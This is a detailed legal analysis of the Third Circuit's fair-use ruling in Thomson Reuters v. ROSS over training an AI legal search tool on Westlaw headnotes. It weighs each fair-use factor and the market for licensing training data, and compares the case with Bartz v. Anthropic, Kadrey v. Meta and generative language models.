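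The developer might pay people to write sample emails, or buy permission to use real ones, and a court following the Third Circuit would surely ask why it hadn't. But in *Sega* the possibility of a licence did not defeat the defence, so a court could not reject the defence just because a licence was available. "Reasonably necessary", the phrase that Bibas took from *Warhol*, suits this case better than asking whether the copying was necessary or just easier. A judge applying it could ask how much worse the product would be without the copied works, and whether the developer had tried anything else.

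ROSS loses even under this more lenient test. It conceded that it could have drawn its questions from the opinions, and it did not show that those questions would have been worse. The court therefore did not need to decide how bad an alternative must be before copying becomes necessary, and that question remains open for future developers.

### Published, and mostly about facts

Under the second factor, the nature of the work, judges mainly consider whether the owner had published the work and how creative it is. An unpublished work gets more protection because authors are entitled to decide when the public first sees their work. This rule hurt *The Nation* in the case over President Ford's memoirs, which the magazine quoted before the book came out. Thomson Reuters had already published its headnotes to Westlaw subscribers.

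The headnotes are also largely factual, since each reports a point of law that a court has stated. According to Brinsa, the panel thought these two features made the factor weigh slightly in ROSS's favor.

Bibas had reached much the same view in 2025. He thought headnotes took editorial judgement but less creativity than a novel, and he quoted the Second Circuit's remark in *Google Books* that the second factor rarely matters much. The finding is consistent with the ruling on originality, which required only minimal creativity.

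ROSS might have hoped the second factor would give it more than a slight advantage. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court gave that factor significant weight because declaring code is bound up with uncopyrightable ideas and because much of its value comes from the programmers who learned it. A headnote is also bound up with an uncopyrightable idea, the legal rule.

A programmer has to type a Java label exactly or the program will not work, but a lawyer can state a rule in other words, and the judge's own version is free. The law favours copying from factual works so that facts can spread, but the facts in these headnotes were already available in the opinions. The panel was right to find that the factor favoured ROSS and to give it little weight.

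### Where the figure of 0.08% comes from

For the third factor, the amount taken, ROSS's lawyer told the judges that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The percentage depends on which headnotes one counts:

| Headnotes | Number | Share of 28 million |
|---|---|---|
| All those that Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of infringing | 21,787 | 0.078% |
| The batch that Bibas examined for summary judgment | 2,830 | 0.010% |
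| Those that he held ROSS had infringed | 2,243 | 0.008% |

ROSS's figure matches the first row. But the appeal concerned only the 2,243 headnotes in the last row, about 0.008% of the total, so ROSS could have cited a share almost ten times smaller.

Each percentage is a poor measure of how much text ROSS took. If the average headnote has fifty words, the 2,243 headnotes contain about 112,000 words, which is as long as a novel. The share is small because Westlaw is so large. If the share were the test, a competitor could take more text from a large publisher than from a small one.

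Brinsa reports that the percentage did not persuade the court, which said that each headnote is a complete work and that ROSS took more than it needed.

The first answer is to measure the copying against each of the 2,243 headnotes rather than against the whole collection. A newspaper that prints one sonnet from a poet's collected works has copied the whole sonnet, however many others the poet wrote. Similarly, a contractor who turned a headnote into a question by reordering its words copied practically the whole headnote.

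*Google v. Oracle* also poses a problem here. The Supreme Court compared the 11,500 lines Google copied with all 2.86 million lines in the Java interface, or about 0.4%, rather than treating each label as a separate work. By that method, ROSS took a much smaller share than Google did in every row of the table.

Headnotes can fairly be distinguished from Java's labels, which belong to one connected system and are not much use individually. Montgomery-Reeves wrote, in a passage on originality quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), that each headnote had to "stand on its own without reference to the opinion or any other headnote". That makes it natural to count headnotes one by one.

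The answer might change if Thomson Reuters relied at trial on its copyright in the collection. Thomson Reuters would then be asking the court to treat Westlaw's headnotes as one large work, and ROSS could reasonably renew its argument about the percentage it copied.

### Why the two courts disagreed about the amount taken

In 2025 Bibas had found that the third factor favored ROSS because its users never saw a headnote. He took this approach from *Google Books*, where the Second Circuit held that Google could fairly copy entire books when it showed users only snippets. The court reasoned that the third factor turns on how much of the work the copier makes available to the public, because readers can use only that part as a substitute.

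The panel asked whether ROSS had copied more than its purpose required. With the opinions freely available and no transformative purpose, it had.

The statute gives the panel some support because it tells judges to consider "the portion used in relation to the copyrighted work as a whole", and ROSS used the headnotes even if it didn't display them. Bibas's approach would also mean that anyone who copies in private almost always wins the third factor, even a company that copies a rival's entire database and keeps it on its own computers.

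Still, Bibas had a point, because a headnote that customers cannot read is less likely to draw them away from Westlaw than one they can. The panel's approach, at least in Brinsa's account, leaves that difference out of the third factor. It also counts the same fact twice. The free alternative available to ROSS first undermined its justification for copying under the first factor, and then made the amount it took excessive under the third, because a copier with no good reason to copy doesn't need any amount.

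Some overlap between the first factor (purpose) and the third (amount used) is unavoidable. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court said that how much a parodist may borrow depends on the parody's purpose, and a court cannot judge whether an amount is reasonable without knowing the purpose. ROSS lost on the third factor largely because it lost on the first, so the third-factor loss is weaker evidence of unfairness than its separate listing suggests.

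The change also spared the panel from having to decide who should win when each side takes two factors, as under Bibas's ruling.

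## Whether ROSS harmed Westlaw's market, and the claimed public benefits

ROSS's lawyer had agreed at the hearing that ROSS competed directly with Westlaw. The fourth factor concerns how ROSS's copying affected Thomson Reuters's market, which is harder to establish. The Supreme Court called this factor the most important of the four in the case over President Ford's memoirs, and Matthew Sag pointed out that Bibas repeated the remark in 2025 "without qualification". The remark needed qualifying because the Court said in *Campbell*, nine years after the Ford case, that judges must weigh all four factors together.

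### What counts as harm, and who has to prove it

Under *Campbell*, a judge assessing market harm has to consider what would happen if the same sort of copying became widespread. If one student photocopies a textbook, the publisher loses at most one sale, but if every student did it, the publisher would sell almost nothing. Harm to the market for adaptations also counts if authors would normally make or license them.

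Lost sales count as market harm only when buyers turn to a substitute, so sales a song loses because a parody ridicules it do not count, just as sales lost to a harsh review would not.

ROSS argued in its opening brief that Thomson Reuters had to prove market harm. Thomson Reuters replied that the copier must show that its use does not compete in the relevant market. According to LawNext's *At 3rd Circuit, Judges Press ROSS and Thomson Reuters on Fair Use* (2026), Judge Bove reminded Davies at the hearing that precedent puts this burden on ROSS. Davies accepted that but said Thomson Reuters was better placed to produce subscriber numbers and customer data.

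Davies had a practical point, since only Thomson Reuters knows how many subscribers cancelled. But each side in a US lawsuit can demand the other's documents before trial, and ROSS could have asked its own customers which service they had used before. A copyright owner with little evidence of market harm can still lose. Sterne Kessler attributed ASTM's loss against UpCodes to its failure to prove that UpCodes had taken its market, but Thomson Reuters had more evidence than ASTM did.

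### Which market to look at

Davies told the judges that the copyrighted work was the individual headnote, and that nobody buys one headnote. If the relevant market is the one for individual headnotes, ROSS did not harm it.

Thomson Reuters answered that subscribers get headnotes through Westlaw, as people once got songs through CDs. The comparison came from the case against Napster, the file-sharing service, in which the Ninth Circuit considered how copying songs affected CD sales. Montgomery-Reeves raised a closer precedent at the hearing, the Third Circuit's *Video Pipeline* (2003). There, a company made its own two-minute previews from Disney films. Disney used its trailers to attract people to its websites, and the court held that unauthorised previews could harm the trailers' value for that purpose. Cendali said the same was true of headnotes, which add to a platform's value even though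 nobody sells them separately.

That seems right, and it would be odd if a publisher lost protection by selling its works in a bundle. But this case differs from both precedents because ROSS's users never saw a headnote, while Napster's users heard the songs and Video Pipeline's customers showed people the previews.

Thomson Reuters also accused ROSS of changing the unit of comparison to suit itself. ROSS compared its copying with all of Westlaw's headnotes when it argued that it had copied very little, but considered only the single headnote when it argued that it had done no harm. As Brinsa describes the opinion, the panel did the reverse, treating each headnote as a complete work when it measured the amount taken and then finding harm in Westlaw's own market. The panel's approach is easier to defend, because a company can own many small works and sell them together. But it makes the effect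 of copying a few thousand headnotes harder to see, since Westlaw offers subscribers so much else.

### The evidence that law firms switched

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS "did not hide its intention" to compete, and mentioned four pieces of evidence:

- ROSS ran advertisements comparing its platform with Westlaw.
- It set prices "in line with" Westlaw's.
- Its executives hoped that it would serve as a substitute.
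- Some law firms switched from Westlaw to ROSS.

According to Thomson Reuters, ROSS co-founder Andrew Arruda said the company hoped firms would switch from Westlaw to ROSS. The public filings do not include the number that did. Davies argued that the record contained no concrete proof of harm, and that some users had switched back from ROSS to Westlaw. Their return limits the harm to Westlaw, but it also suggests that they treated the two products as alternatives.

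The evidence on price is less clear, though ROSS sought Westlaw's customers whatever it charged. One advertisement offered every feature of ROSS "for as low as $69/month", and Stevens & Lee report Thomson Reuters's argument that ROSS sold itself as a cheaper replacement. Both seem inconsistent with prices "in line with" Westlaw's, unless ROSS's prices varied from year to year or between large and small firms.

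### Whether Westlaw lost customers to the copying or to a better product

Those who raise the main objection accept all of this. They argue that copyright gives Thomson Reuters the right to stop others from replacing its headnotes with copies, but not to stop a rival from building a search engine that lawyers like better. ROSS's customers could not read the headnotes on ROSS, so none of them left Westlaw to get them elsewhere.

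ROSS had a precedent in *Sony v. Connectix*, where the Ninth Circuit said that losing some console sales to a legitimate competitor did not rule out fair use. Copyright in the console's software did not give Sony control over every device that could play its games.

The advertisement itself helps ROSS here. Here is how it compared the two products, and whether each advantage came from the memos:

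| Westlaw, according to ROSS | ROSS, according to ROSS | Did the memos help? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts lasting years | Monthly contracts | No |
| Dozens of complicated plans, with extra charges | Every feature from $69 a month | No |
| Thousands of results to filter | Relevant cases first | Yes |
| A bad search experience | Understands questions in plain language | Perhaps |
| An outdated design | An interface "made for 2020" | No |

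A firm that switched because it was tired of long contracts would have switched even if ROSS had never used the headnotes. ROSS also entered the market in 2015, before it trained its algorithm on the memos, so its earliest customers may have chosen a product that was built without them.

Thomson Reuters replied that ROSS had built its platform on infringing content, whether or not that content appears in the finished product. It cited *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), in which a California judge said that training could harm authors even if the AI's output infringed nothing, a theory known as market dilution. This reply addresses the part of the objection about what users see. A company can lose sales because a rival secretly used its work, but the copying isn't necessarily responsible for every sale it loses to that rival.

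To separate the two kinds of harm, one would have to compare the real ROSS with a ROSS that had written its questions from judicial opinions. Suppose that 100 firms left Westlaw for ROSS. These figures are invented:

| | If headnotes improved ROSS a little | If headnotes improved ROSS a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that left for the real ROSS | 100 | 100 |
| Firms that would have left anyway | 90 | 20 |
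| Firms lost because of the copying | 10 | 80 |

The public evidence concerns only the first row. If ROSS had written every question itself, the advertisements, the prices and the executives' hopes would have been the same, and at least some firms would probably still have switched.

ROSS admitted that it could have written its questions from the opinions, which hurt it on other issues but could have helped it on market harm. Thomson Reuters also stressed that ROSS's own expert thought it could have developed the platform independently. If a platform built without copying would have been just as good, the copying took few customers from Westlaw. But ROSS also told the judges that it was a start-up under time pressure. Copying must then have brought the product to market sooner, and any customers ROSS won in the meantime are a loss that the copying caused.

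The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in the Ford case. *Time* magazine had agreed to print an extract from the memoirs, but cancelled and refused to pay the remaining $12,500 after *The Nation* published its article. The Court said that once an owner shows a reasonable probability that the infringement caused a loss, the copier has to show that the loss would have happened anyway. That would be hard for ROSS, which would need evidence about why firms switched, or a test of how its search engine performed without the memos.

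According to Brinsa, the panel found that the fourth fair use factor, market effect, favored Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's market. That result is defensible because ROSS had the burden of proof. But this reasoning describes the harm too broadly, since it would apply equally to a competitor that had not copied the headnotes.

Thomson Reuters had a better argument under the test of widespread copying. The company argued that it would have little reason to keep paying editors to write headnotes if any rival could train its search engine on them, because its spending would improve every competing product as well as its own. This harm comes from the copying, since rivals who wrote their own questions would not benefit from Westlaw's editing. The argument is a prediction, and Westlaw would still have subscribers who wanted to read the headnotes, but it doesn't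 depend on guessing why a particular firm cancelled its subscription.

### Cheaper research and new legal technology

In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court said that judges should also compare the public benefits the copying is likely to produce with the copyright owner's losses. ROSS said its use of headnotes had "radically promoted scientific progress" and increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025).

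The claim about access is plausible for a solo lawyer who could afford $69 a month but not Westlaw. It is much weaker if, as Thomson Reuters argued in its brief, ROSS charged about as much as Westlaw. Thomson Reuters added that judicial opinions are free to everyone anyway.

ROSS's larger difficulty is that the Supreme Court referred to benefits from the *copying*, while ROSS described the benefits of its whole product, including the plain-language questions and the monthly contracts. Thomson Reuters did much the same when it blamed the copying for every customer who preferred that product. Both sides should have to compare ROSS's product with what ROSS could have built without the copying. If ROSS could have built an equally good search engine from the opinions alone, the public would have had the benefit without the infringement, perhaps a year or two later.

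ROSS also warned that without fair use "no innovator will attempt to apply AI to new legal access projects". A group of newer legal research companies, under the name Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), filed a brief supporting ROSS in September 2025. Stanford Law School's Juelsgaard Clinic announced the brief as a call to protect innovation in legal search. These companies know the business, but many newcomers would also gain from a ruling that let them train on an established publisher's work. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists a brief for Thomson Reuters from RELX, which also had an interest in the outcome because it owns Lexis and has its own headnotes to protect.

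Thomson Reuters denied that ROSS had been much of an innovator. It said it had launched a search engine in 1992 that ranked results by probability, and Cendali told the judges that ROSS's founders "really were latecomers". Thomson Reuters also pointed out that Lexis and Bloomberg offer legal research tools without copying Westlaw.

Those examples are weaker evidence than Thomson Reuters suggests. Lexis has its own editors and decades of its own headnotes, so its success does not show that a company with a few million dollars could do the same. ROSS's concession is better evidence because it comes from the start-up in question. Copyright also has public benefits, as Bibas emphasised in 2025 when he wrote that copyrights "encourage people to develop things that help society", giving legal research tools as his example. Westlaw's headnotes are useful to lawyers too, and someone has to pay to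 produce them.

### AI development and national security

ROSS went further and said that copyright would "halt AI development" if the ruling stood. Thomson Reuters replied that development had continued rapidly since Bibas's decision and that many AI companies pay for their training material. Crouch (2025), in *Headnote Wars in the AI Space*, thought the case could significantly affect AI across industries but did not predict a halt.

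The continued progress is weak evidence that the ruling is harmless, because a trial court's decision does not bind other courts, this one was under appeal, and two California judges had since sided with AI companies on training. But ROSS's prediction was also far too broad. Bibas had ruled on a company that copied a competitor's work to build a competing product, and most AI developers do not compete with most of the authors whose work they use.

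Of the public benefits ROSS claimed, national security was the most ambitious and the least related to legal research. ROSS had raised the argument in its opening brief, and Thomson Reuters answered that nothing in the record supported it. ROSS repeated it in a letter to the court on March 12, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). The letter pointed to two filings by Anthropic, an AI company in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, that had reached the public docket three days earlier. ROSS said the filings confirmed that a finding of fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, because the government "heavily relies on AI models" that need training data.

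Even if the government relies on such models, the argument does little to help ROSS. The Air Force relies on aircraft, but manufacturers still have to pay for the aluminium. ROSS would need to show that developers could not build the models if they had to pay for their training material or find alternatives. It would also need to show that its own case, which involved a product that found passages in judicial opinions for law firms, raised that problem.

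In September 2026, in the last weeks of the appeal, ROSS pointed the court to a statement by the US Justice Department on AI. Thomson Reuters responded that the statement did not support a fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The judges were free to disagree with the department, because courts decide for themselves what the Copyright Act means. The government had also not filed a brief supporting ROSS in the appeal. None of the 22 supporting briefs that ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists came from it.

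ROSS did not win the fourth fair use factor, market effect, despite the claimed public benefits. Early in the opinion, Montgomery-Reeves mentioned ROSS's accusation that Thomson Reuters wanted to "squelch innovative AI technology", but she treated the case as an ordinary copyright dispute.

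## The market for licensing AI training data

Thomson Reuters said ROSS had also cost it a licensing fee. If ROSS needed permission to train on headnotes, Thomson Reuters could have charged for it. The lost fee is a second kind of market harm, which does not depend on losing subscribers. For example, if someone films a novel without permission, the novelist may sell more copies than ever and still lose the fee for the film rights.

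According to the law firm Baker Botts, Thomson Reuters claimed that ROSS had built a substitute for Westlaw, interfered with Thomson Reuters' exclusive use of its own content for AI training, and damaged a potential market for licensing that content to others. The licensing claim is the hardest to assess because Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence and could not name another licensee.

### When a possible fee counts

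The leading case on lost licensing fees is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). The oil company Texaco employed several hundred researchers, who photocopied articles from scientific journals. To keep the trial manageable, the two sides focused on one researcher chosen at random, who had copied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*, mostly to keep in his files.

The publishers sold subscriptions and had no conventional market for single articles, just as there is none for single headnotes. The Second Circuit found the evidence of lost subscriptions weak, since Texaco would probably have bought only a few more. But companies could pay for permission to photocopy through the Copyright Clearance Center, a licensing organisation founded in the 1970s. The loss of those licensing fees helped the publishers win the fourth fair use factor, and the court rejected Texaco's defence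 by two votes to one.

The judges saw that this reasoning could apply to every copier, because any copier could in theory have paid a fee. So they counted only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Film rights in a novel are a traditional market. Photocopying fees were newer, but by 1994 companies had a workable way to pay them. In *Campbell*, decided the same year, the Supreme Court excluded the market for parodies and harsh reviews because authors are unlikely to license attacks on their own work.

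There was no traditional market for headnotes as training data, so Thomson Reuters had to argue that one was likely to develop.

### What the two courts said about headnotes

In 2023 Bibas left the fourth factor to a jury, partly because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters meant to license its headnotes for AI training, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. By 2025 he no longer thought Thomson Reuters's intent mattered. Matthew Sag quotes his view that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tools on the data.

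"Enough" referred to the fourth factor. Bibas still weighed all four factors and also found that ROSS meant to build a substitute for Westlaw. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), he faulted ROSS for not producing enough evidence that there was no potential market for training data. The absence of a potential market is very hard to prove, since almost anything might find a buyer one day.

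The appeals court also found that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly ...", according to Mills (2026) in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. Mills adds that the court noted that Thomson Reuters used headnotes to train its own AI products, and concluded that the absence of licences to others did not disprove a market.

Mills takes this to mean that AI training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The quoted words do not go that far, since they concern one part of one factor. Mills also writes that an emerging market is enough for the fourth factor to weigh against the copier. The panel did not need to go even that far because, as Brinsa reports, it had found that ROSS was building a substitute. Mills's article calls for some caution because he also writes that the Third Circuit affirmed a finding in *Bartz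 v. Anthropic*, a California case that never came before that court.

The likeliest reading is that the training market supported a conclusion for which the panel already had stronger evidence.

Sterne Kessler reports that Thomson Reuters relied heavily at the hearing on who had to prove market harm, and that the court questioned whether the burden of proof should drive the analysis at all. This may explain why the panel cited evidence that a market existed, whereas Judge Bibas had relied on ROSS's failure to disprove one.

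### The evidence for a market

Montgomery-Reeves noted that Thomson Reuters had trained WestSearch Plus on headnotes. This weakens the argument ROSS made to the judges, as reported by Sterne Kessler, that there was no training market because ROSS was "the only one[] who used headnotes for AI".

Thomson Reuters's use of headnotes to train WestSearch Plus shows that they are useful for training, but not that anyone buys or sells them for that purpose. Any harm ROSS's copying did to that use was a loss of exclusivity, which Thomson Reuters had claimed separately from lost fees.

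Thomson Reuters also pointed to the $1 million ROSS paid LegalEase for the bulk memos after Thomson Reuters refused ROSS a licence. The payment shows that a buyer was willing to pay for training questions. It is weaker evidence of what permission to use the headnotes was worth, because LegalEase did not own them and was selling its staff's work, including the search for graded passages.

Permission to use the headnotes was worth roughly what using them saved ROSS. That would be up to $1 million if writing the questions from opinions would have doubled the cost of the memos, but very little if the two methods cost about the same.

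The AI Coalition for Data Integrity filed a brief with the Writers Guild of America West and others, arguing that ROSS had undermined an "established" market for AI training data. For news and books, that description is now fair:

- In 2024 OpenAI agreed to license material from News Corp's newspapers. *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years.
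- Later that year HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence to train an AI model.
- In 2025 *The New York Times* licensed its journalism to Amazon for uses that included training.

Thomson Reuters also licenses content for generative AI, and in its 2024 results it attributed part of the growth at its Reuters news agency to that licensing. It is evidently willing to license text to AI companies that do not compete with Westlaw.

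None of these deals covered headnotes. A closer example from legal publishing is the 2025 alliance between Lexis and Harvey, a start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers. Harvey's users gained access to Lexis's case law and citation service, but looking up material in a database is different from training a model on it. Most of the evidence for a headnote market therefore comes from deals for other kinds of writing.

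The timing also weakens Thomson Reuters's claim. ROSS bought its memos before the lawsuit began in 2020, while the large licensing deals started around 2023. *Texaco* allows for markets that don't exist yet, so this gap does not defeat the claim. But a market that "is rapidly developing" in 2026 is weak evidence of what Thomson Reuters could have earned when ROSS did its copying.

AI companies may also pay for licences for reasons other than needing permission. A licence can give them well-organised files and new articles, and it removes the risk of a lawsuit. A judge therefore cannot infer from the payments alone that the law required them.

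### The circularity objection

The main objection to counting lost fees is that the argument assumes its own conclusion. Applied to ROSS, it goes like this:

1. Thomson Reuters says the copying was unfair partly because ROSS did not pay a licence fee.
2. ROSS owed a fee only if it needed permission.
3. ROSS needed permission only if its use was not fair.
4. To count the fee as a loss, a judge must therefore assume that the use was not fair, which is what the judge is trying to decide.

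Suppose that permission would have cost $200,000. Thomson Reuters lost that money only if ROSS's use was not fair, because it had no right to charge for a fair use. A judge therefore cannot use the lost fee to decide whether the use was fair.

By contrast, if a law firm cancels Westlaw and signs up with ROSS, Westlaw loses a customer regardless of how a judge later rules on fair use.

The objection also applies far beyond AI, because every copyright owner can say that the copier should have paid. A historian who quotes a letter could have offered the copyright owner money. If judges always counted the lost fee as harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court quoted a leading copyright treatise's warning about this danger.

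Judge Jacobs, dissenting in *Texaco*, pointed out that relying on an existing market can also be circular. Companies would pay for photocopying only if courts rejected their fair use defence, but the majority rejected that defence partly because a market for photocopying fees existed. The same could happen with training data if a ruling against one developer persuades others to buy licences, which then become evidence against the next developer.

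The majority in *Texaco* replied that the reasoning is circular only if "the availability of payment is conclusive against fair use". It thought an easy way to pay could make unlicensed copying less fair, as one consideration among several.

Giving little weight to an argument that assumes its conclusion limits the damage but does not make the argument sound. The stronger part of the reply is about practical obstacles. Someone who copies a work sometimes has a good excuse for not asking permission, such as having to find thousands of owners who are each owed a few cents. An organisation that collects the fees in one place removes that excuse. A judge can check whether such an organisation exists without first deciding whether the use is fair.

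A court can also avoid this problem by first deciding whether the use is transformative. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher had put seven small images of concert posters and tickets into a history of the Grateful Dead after talks about a licence failed. The Second Circuit held that the use was transformative and did not count the owner's lost licence fee. Under this approach, the fee counts only if the judge has other reasons to think the owner controls the use.

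That does remove the circularity, but it also makes the lost licensing fee much less important, because the outcome then depends mostly on the first factor, the purpose of the use. A copier who loses on that factor also loses on licensing, for largely the same reason.

### An owner who refuses to sell

Thomson Reuters's case is a difficult test for both replies because the company would not license the headnotes to ROSS. Texaco could have paid the Copyright Clearance Center, but ROSS had no way to buy the headnotes, so the *Texaco* majority's point about easy payment does not help Thomson Reuters.

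It is also hard to say what licensing fee Thomson Reuters lost. If ROSS had respected its refusal to grant a license, ROSS would have written its questions from judicial opinions or given up, and Thomson Reuters would have received nothing either way.

Thomson Reuters could answer that other buyers matter more than ROSS, because courts consider the effect of widespread copying, and nobody would pay to train on headnotes if everyone could do it for free. That argument is sound but limited, because the most likely buyers are companies building legal search tools. Many of them compete with Westlaw, so Thomson Reuters would probably refuse them a license, as it refused ROSS. There may be other buyers, such as a bank that wants software to search its own legal files, but the public evidence does not show how many there are or what they would pay.

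Thomson Reuters has a stronger argument under the approach based on purpose. The panel found little new purpose in ROSS's use, so Thomson Reuters was entitled to control that use, including by refusing a license.

*Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998) supports such a right. A publisher sold a book of 643 trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The show's owner had expressed little interest in publishing trivia books, but the Second Circuit said that the law must respect that choice. The case is fairly similar to ROSS's, since ROSS's contractors also turned someone else's work into questions.

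Although *Castle Rock* protects an owner's decision to stay out of a market, it does not show that the owner lost licensing income. Thomson Reuters's real complaint was that it had lost an advantage over its rivals. It had millions of headnotes to train WestSearch Plus on, and ROSS had used some of them without permission to train a competing tool. WestSearch Plus is good evidence of that loss. But the advantage is valuable mainly because better search attracts subscribers, so this harm is difficult to separate from market substitution.

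A rule that counted licensing harm only when the owner had offered a licence would be easy to evade. Thomson Reuters might have offered ROSS a licence for $50 million, knowing that a start-up could not pay, and then claimed the fee as a loss. Refusing to license a rival should not count heavily against an owner, but it does leave little support for a claim of lost fees. The panel had good reason to base its analysis of the fourth factor mainly on substitution.

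### The Copyright Office and two California judges

The US Copyright Office said in May 2025, in the pre-publication version of its report on training generative AI, that the fourth fair use factor will count against unlicensed training where licences are available to meet developers' needs. It said the factor may favour the developer if the barriers to licensing some kinds of work prove insurmountable, because there is then no working market to harm. The Office's advice does not bind courts.

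This is close to the stronger part of the *Texaco* majority's reply. It suits a developer that needs millions of works from owners it cannot trace, but it suits ROSS's case less well. The headnotes have a single owner, whom ROSS found and asked for a license, and the only barrier was the owner's refusal. If a refusal counts as an insurmountable barrier, owners weaken their own rights by saying no, but if it does not, a developer could lose because of a "market" in which it could not buy anything.

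A month later, two federal trial judges in California declined to count lost fees for AI training licences. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), authors objected to Anthropic's use of their books to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup accepted that a market for such licences could develop, but wrote that it was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria reached the same result in *Kadrey v. Meta*, relying on the circularity objection. He reasoned that if lost fees for a transformative use counted, the fourth factor would always favour the owner. Under this reasoning, the demand for licences in that case made no difference, even though Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on them before it used pirated copies.

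The contrast with ROSS's case looks strange because the authors suing in California wanted to be paid for training but could not count their lost fees as harm, while Thomson Reuters had turned away a buyer and still benefited from a licensing market.

The first factor probably explains why the courts treated lost licensing fees differently. Both California judges thought that training a generative model on books was highly transformative, whereas the Third Circuit thought ROSS's use was barely transformative. A rule that counts lost fees only for uses that are not transformative would fit all three decisions. It would also fit *Texaco*, because the researchers in that case copied articles to read and consult, just as subscribers do.

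The Copyright Office did not limit its view in that way, and the words Mills quotes from the Third Circuit contain no such limit. An author suing over a generative model could therefore cite them even if a judge finds the training transformative, and the judge would then have to choose between the Office's approach and Chhabria's.

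## What the ruling settles and leaves open for generative AI

The court mentioned generative AI mainly to distinguish it from ROSS's system, which Montgomery-Reeves wrote "would not create any new expression". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasized this distinction, but that copyright lawyers expect pending AI suits to test its reasoning almost immediately.

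A footnote in the opinion defines AI broadly, as machine learning in which software analyses data to learn a task. This covers both ChatGPT and ROSS's ranking model, so another judge could apply the court's reasoning to a generative system without contradicting the definition.

### The holding and the reasons behind it

A court's holding is the ruling it needed to make to decide the dispute in front of it. Here it is roughly that a company may not copy a competitor's original headnotes to train a search tool meant to replace that competitor's product, when it could have used free material instead. Trial judges in the Third Circuit have to follow this in similar cases. The reasons behind it are more general, and judges anywhere may borrow them:

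- Training is a step towards a product, so a judge should ask what the product is for. TechSpot quotes the court's finding that ROSS trained its program "for the benefit of its legal-research platform".
- A developer cannot justify copying merely because it was easier than using free material.
- A short item can count as a complete work, however large the collection it came from.
- A product can harm the owner's market even if its users never see the copied work.
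- A developing market for training licences counts against the copier.

Brinsa thinks it is a mistake to read the decision as a ruling on ChatGPT, but expects its method to have wider influence than its holding. Mondaq's *AI Training Fair Use and the Burdens of Being First* similarly noted that many findings in the 2025 trial ruling did not depend on whether ROSS's AI was generative.

### ROSS compared with a large language model

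A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment, and after trillions of predictions the model can write fluently on most subjects. ROSS's model also learned from examples, but it could only produce a score for each passage.

| | ROSS | Large language model | Whom the Third Circuit's reasoning favours | Confidence |
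|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer copied | Short, mostly factual summaries | Almost every kind of text, including novels | Owners, if the work is creative | High, but this counts for little |
| Free substitutes | Ten million judicial opinions | Old books, government documents and openly licensed text | Unclear | Low |
| Output | Quotations from opinions | New text, and sometimes memorised text | Developers if the text is new, owners if it is memorised | Moderate for new text, high for memorised text |
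| Number of purposes | One | Thousands | Developers | Moderate |
| Competition with the works copied | Direct and intended | Varies from work to work | Owners whose customers the product is meant to win | High |

The availability of free substitutes is the hardest of these to judge. No developer needs any particular novel, and the free material is better than one might expect. In 2025 the nonprofit EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two small models on it that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 of the same size. An author could cite this as proof that developers copy books for convenience. A developer would answer that Llama 2 was two years old by then, and that nobody has built a leading model from free text alone. ROSS made the question easy by conceding that it could have used the judicial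 opinions instead, and OpenAI is unlikely to concede anything similar.

The output of a language model can help either side. New writing is stronger evidence of a new purpose than a list of quotations. But a language model can also repeat its training text, whereas ROSS's product contained no headnotes to show users. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) cites research by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, who found that one of Meta's models had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but that most models had not memorised most books. If a chatbot reproduces a novel on request, the novelist has a strong claim under any of the decisions discussed here.

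The same model may help one person plan a holiday and another check a contract, so a judge could describe its purpose in different ways. The judge could describe it generally, as producing text on request, which is unlike the purpose of almost any book, or focus on the function that most resembles the plaintiff's work. *Warhol* gives the second approach some support, though it decided only whether one magazine licence was fair. Under that approach, a developer might win against a poet but lose against a publisher of legal summaries over the same model.

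### Bartz v. Anthropic

The two California decisions of June 2025 were about language models, so they are a better guide than ROSS to how a judge might treat ChatGPT. But both came from trial judges, so neither binds other courts.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over Anthropic's use of their books to train Claude. Anthropic had built a library by downloading more than seven million pirated copies of books from sites such as Library Genesis. Later it added millions of printed books, which it bought, scanned and threw away. It trained its models on selections from this library but also meant to keep books it might never use for training.

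Judge Alsup ruled on each use separately on June 23:

- Training on the books was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" and compared the model to a reader who learns from books in order to write something different. The authors did not claim that Claude had given its users copies of their books.
- Scanning the purchased books was fair use, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with one digital copy and did not pass it on to anyone outside the company.
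- Keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, even though Anthropic later used some of them for training.

The claims over the pirated library were to go to trial, and Alsup let the authors represent other copyright owners in a class action. A US court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work, with the highest sums for wilful infringement. With roughly 480,000 works in the case, Anthropic faced potential damages of between $360 million and $72 billion.

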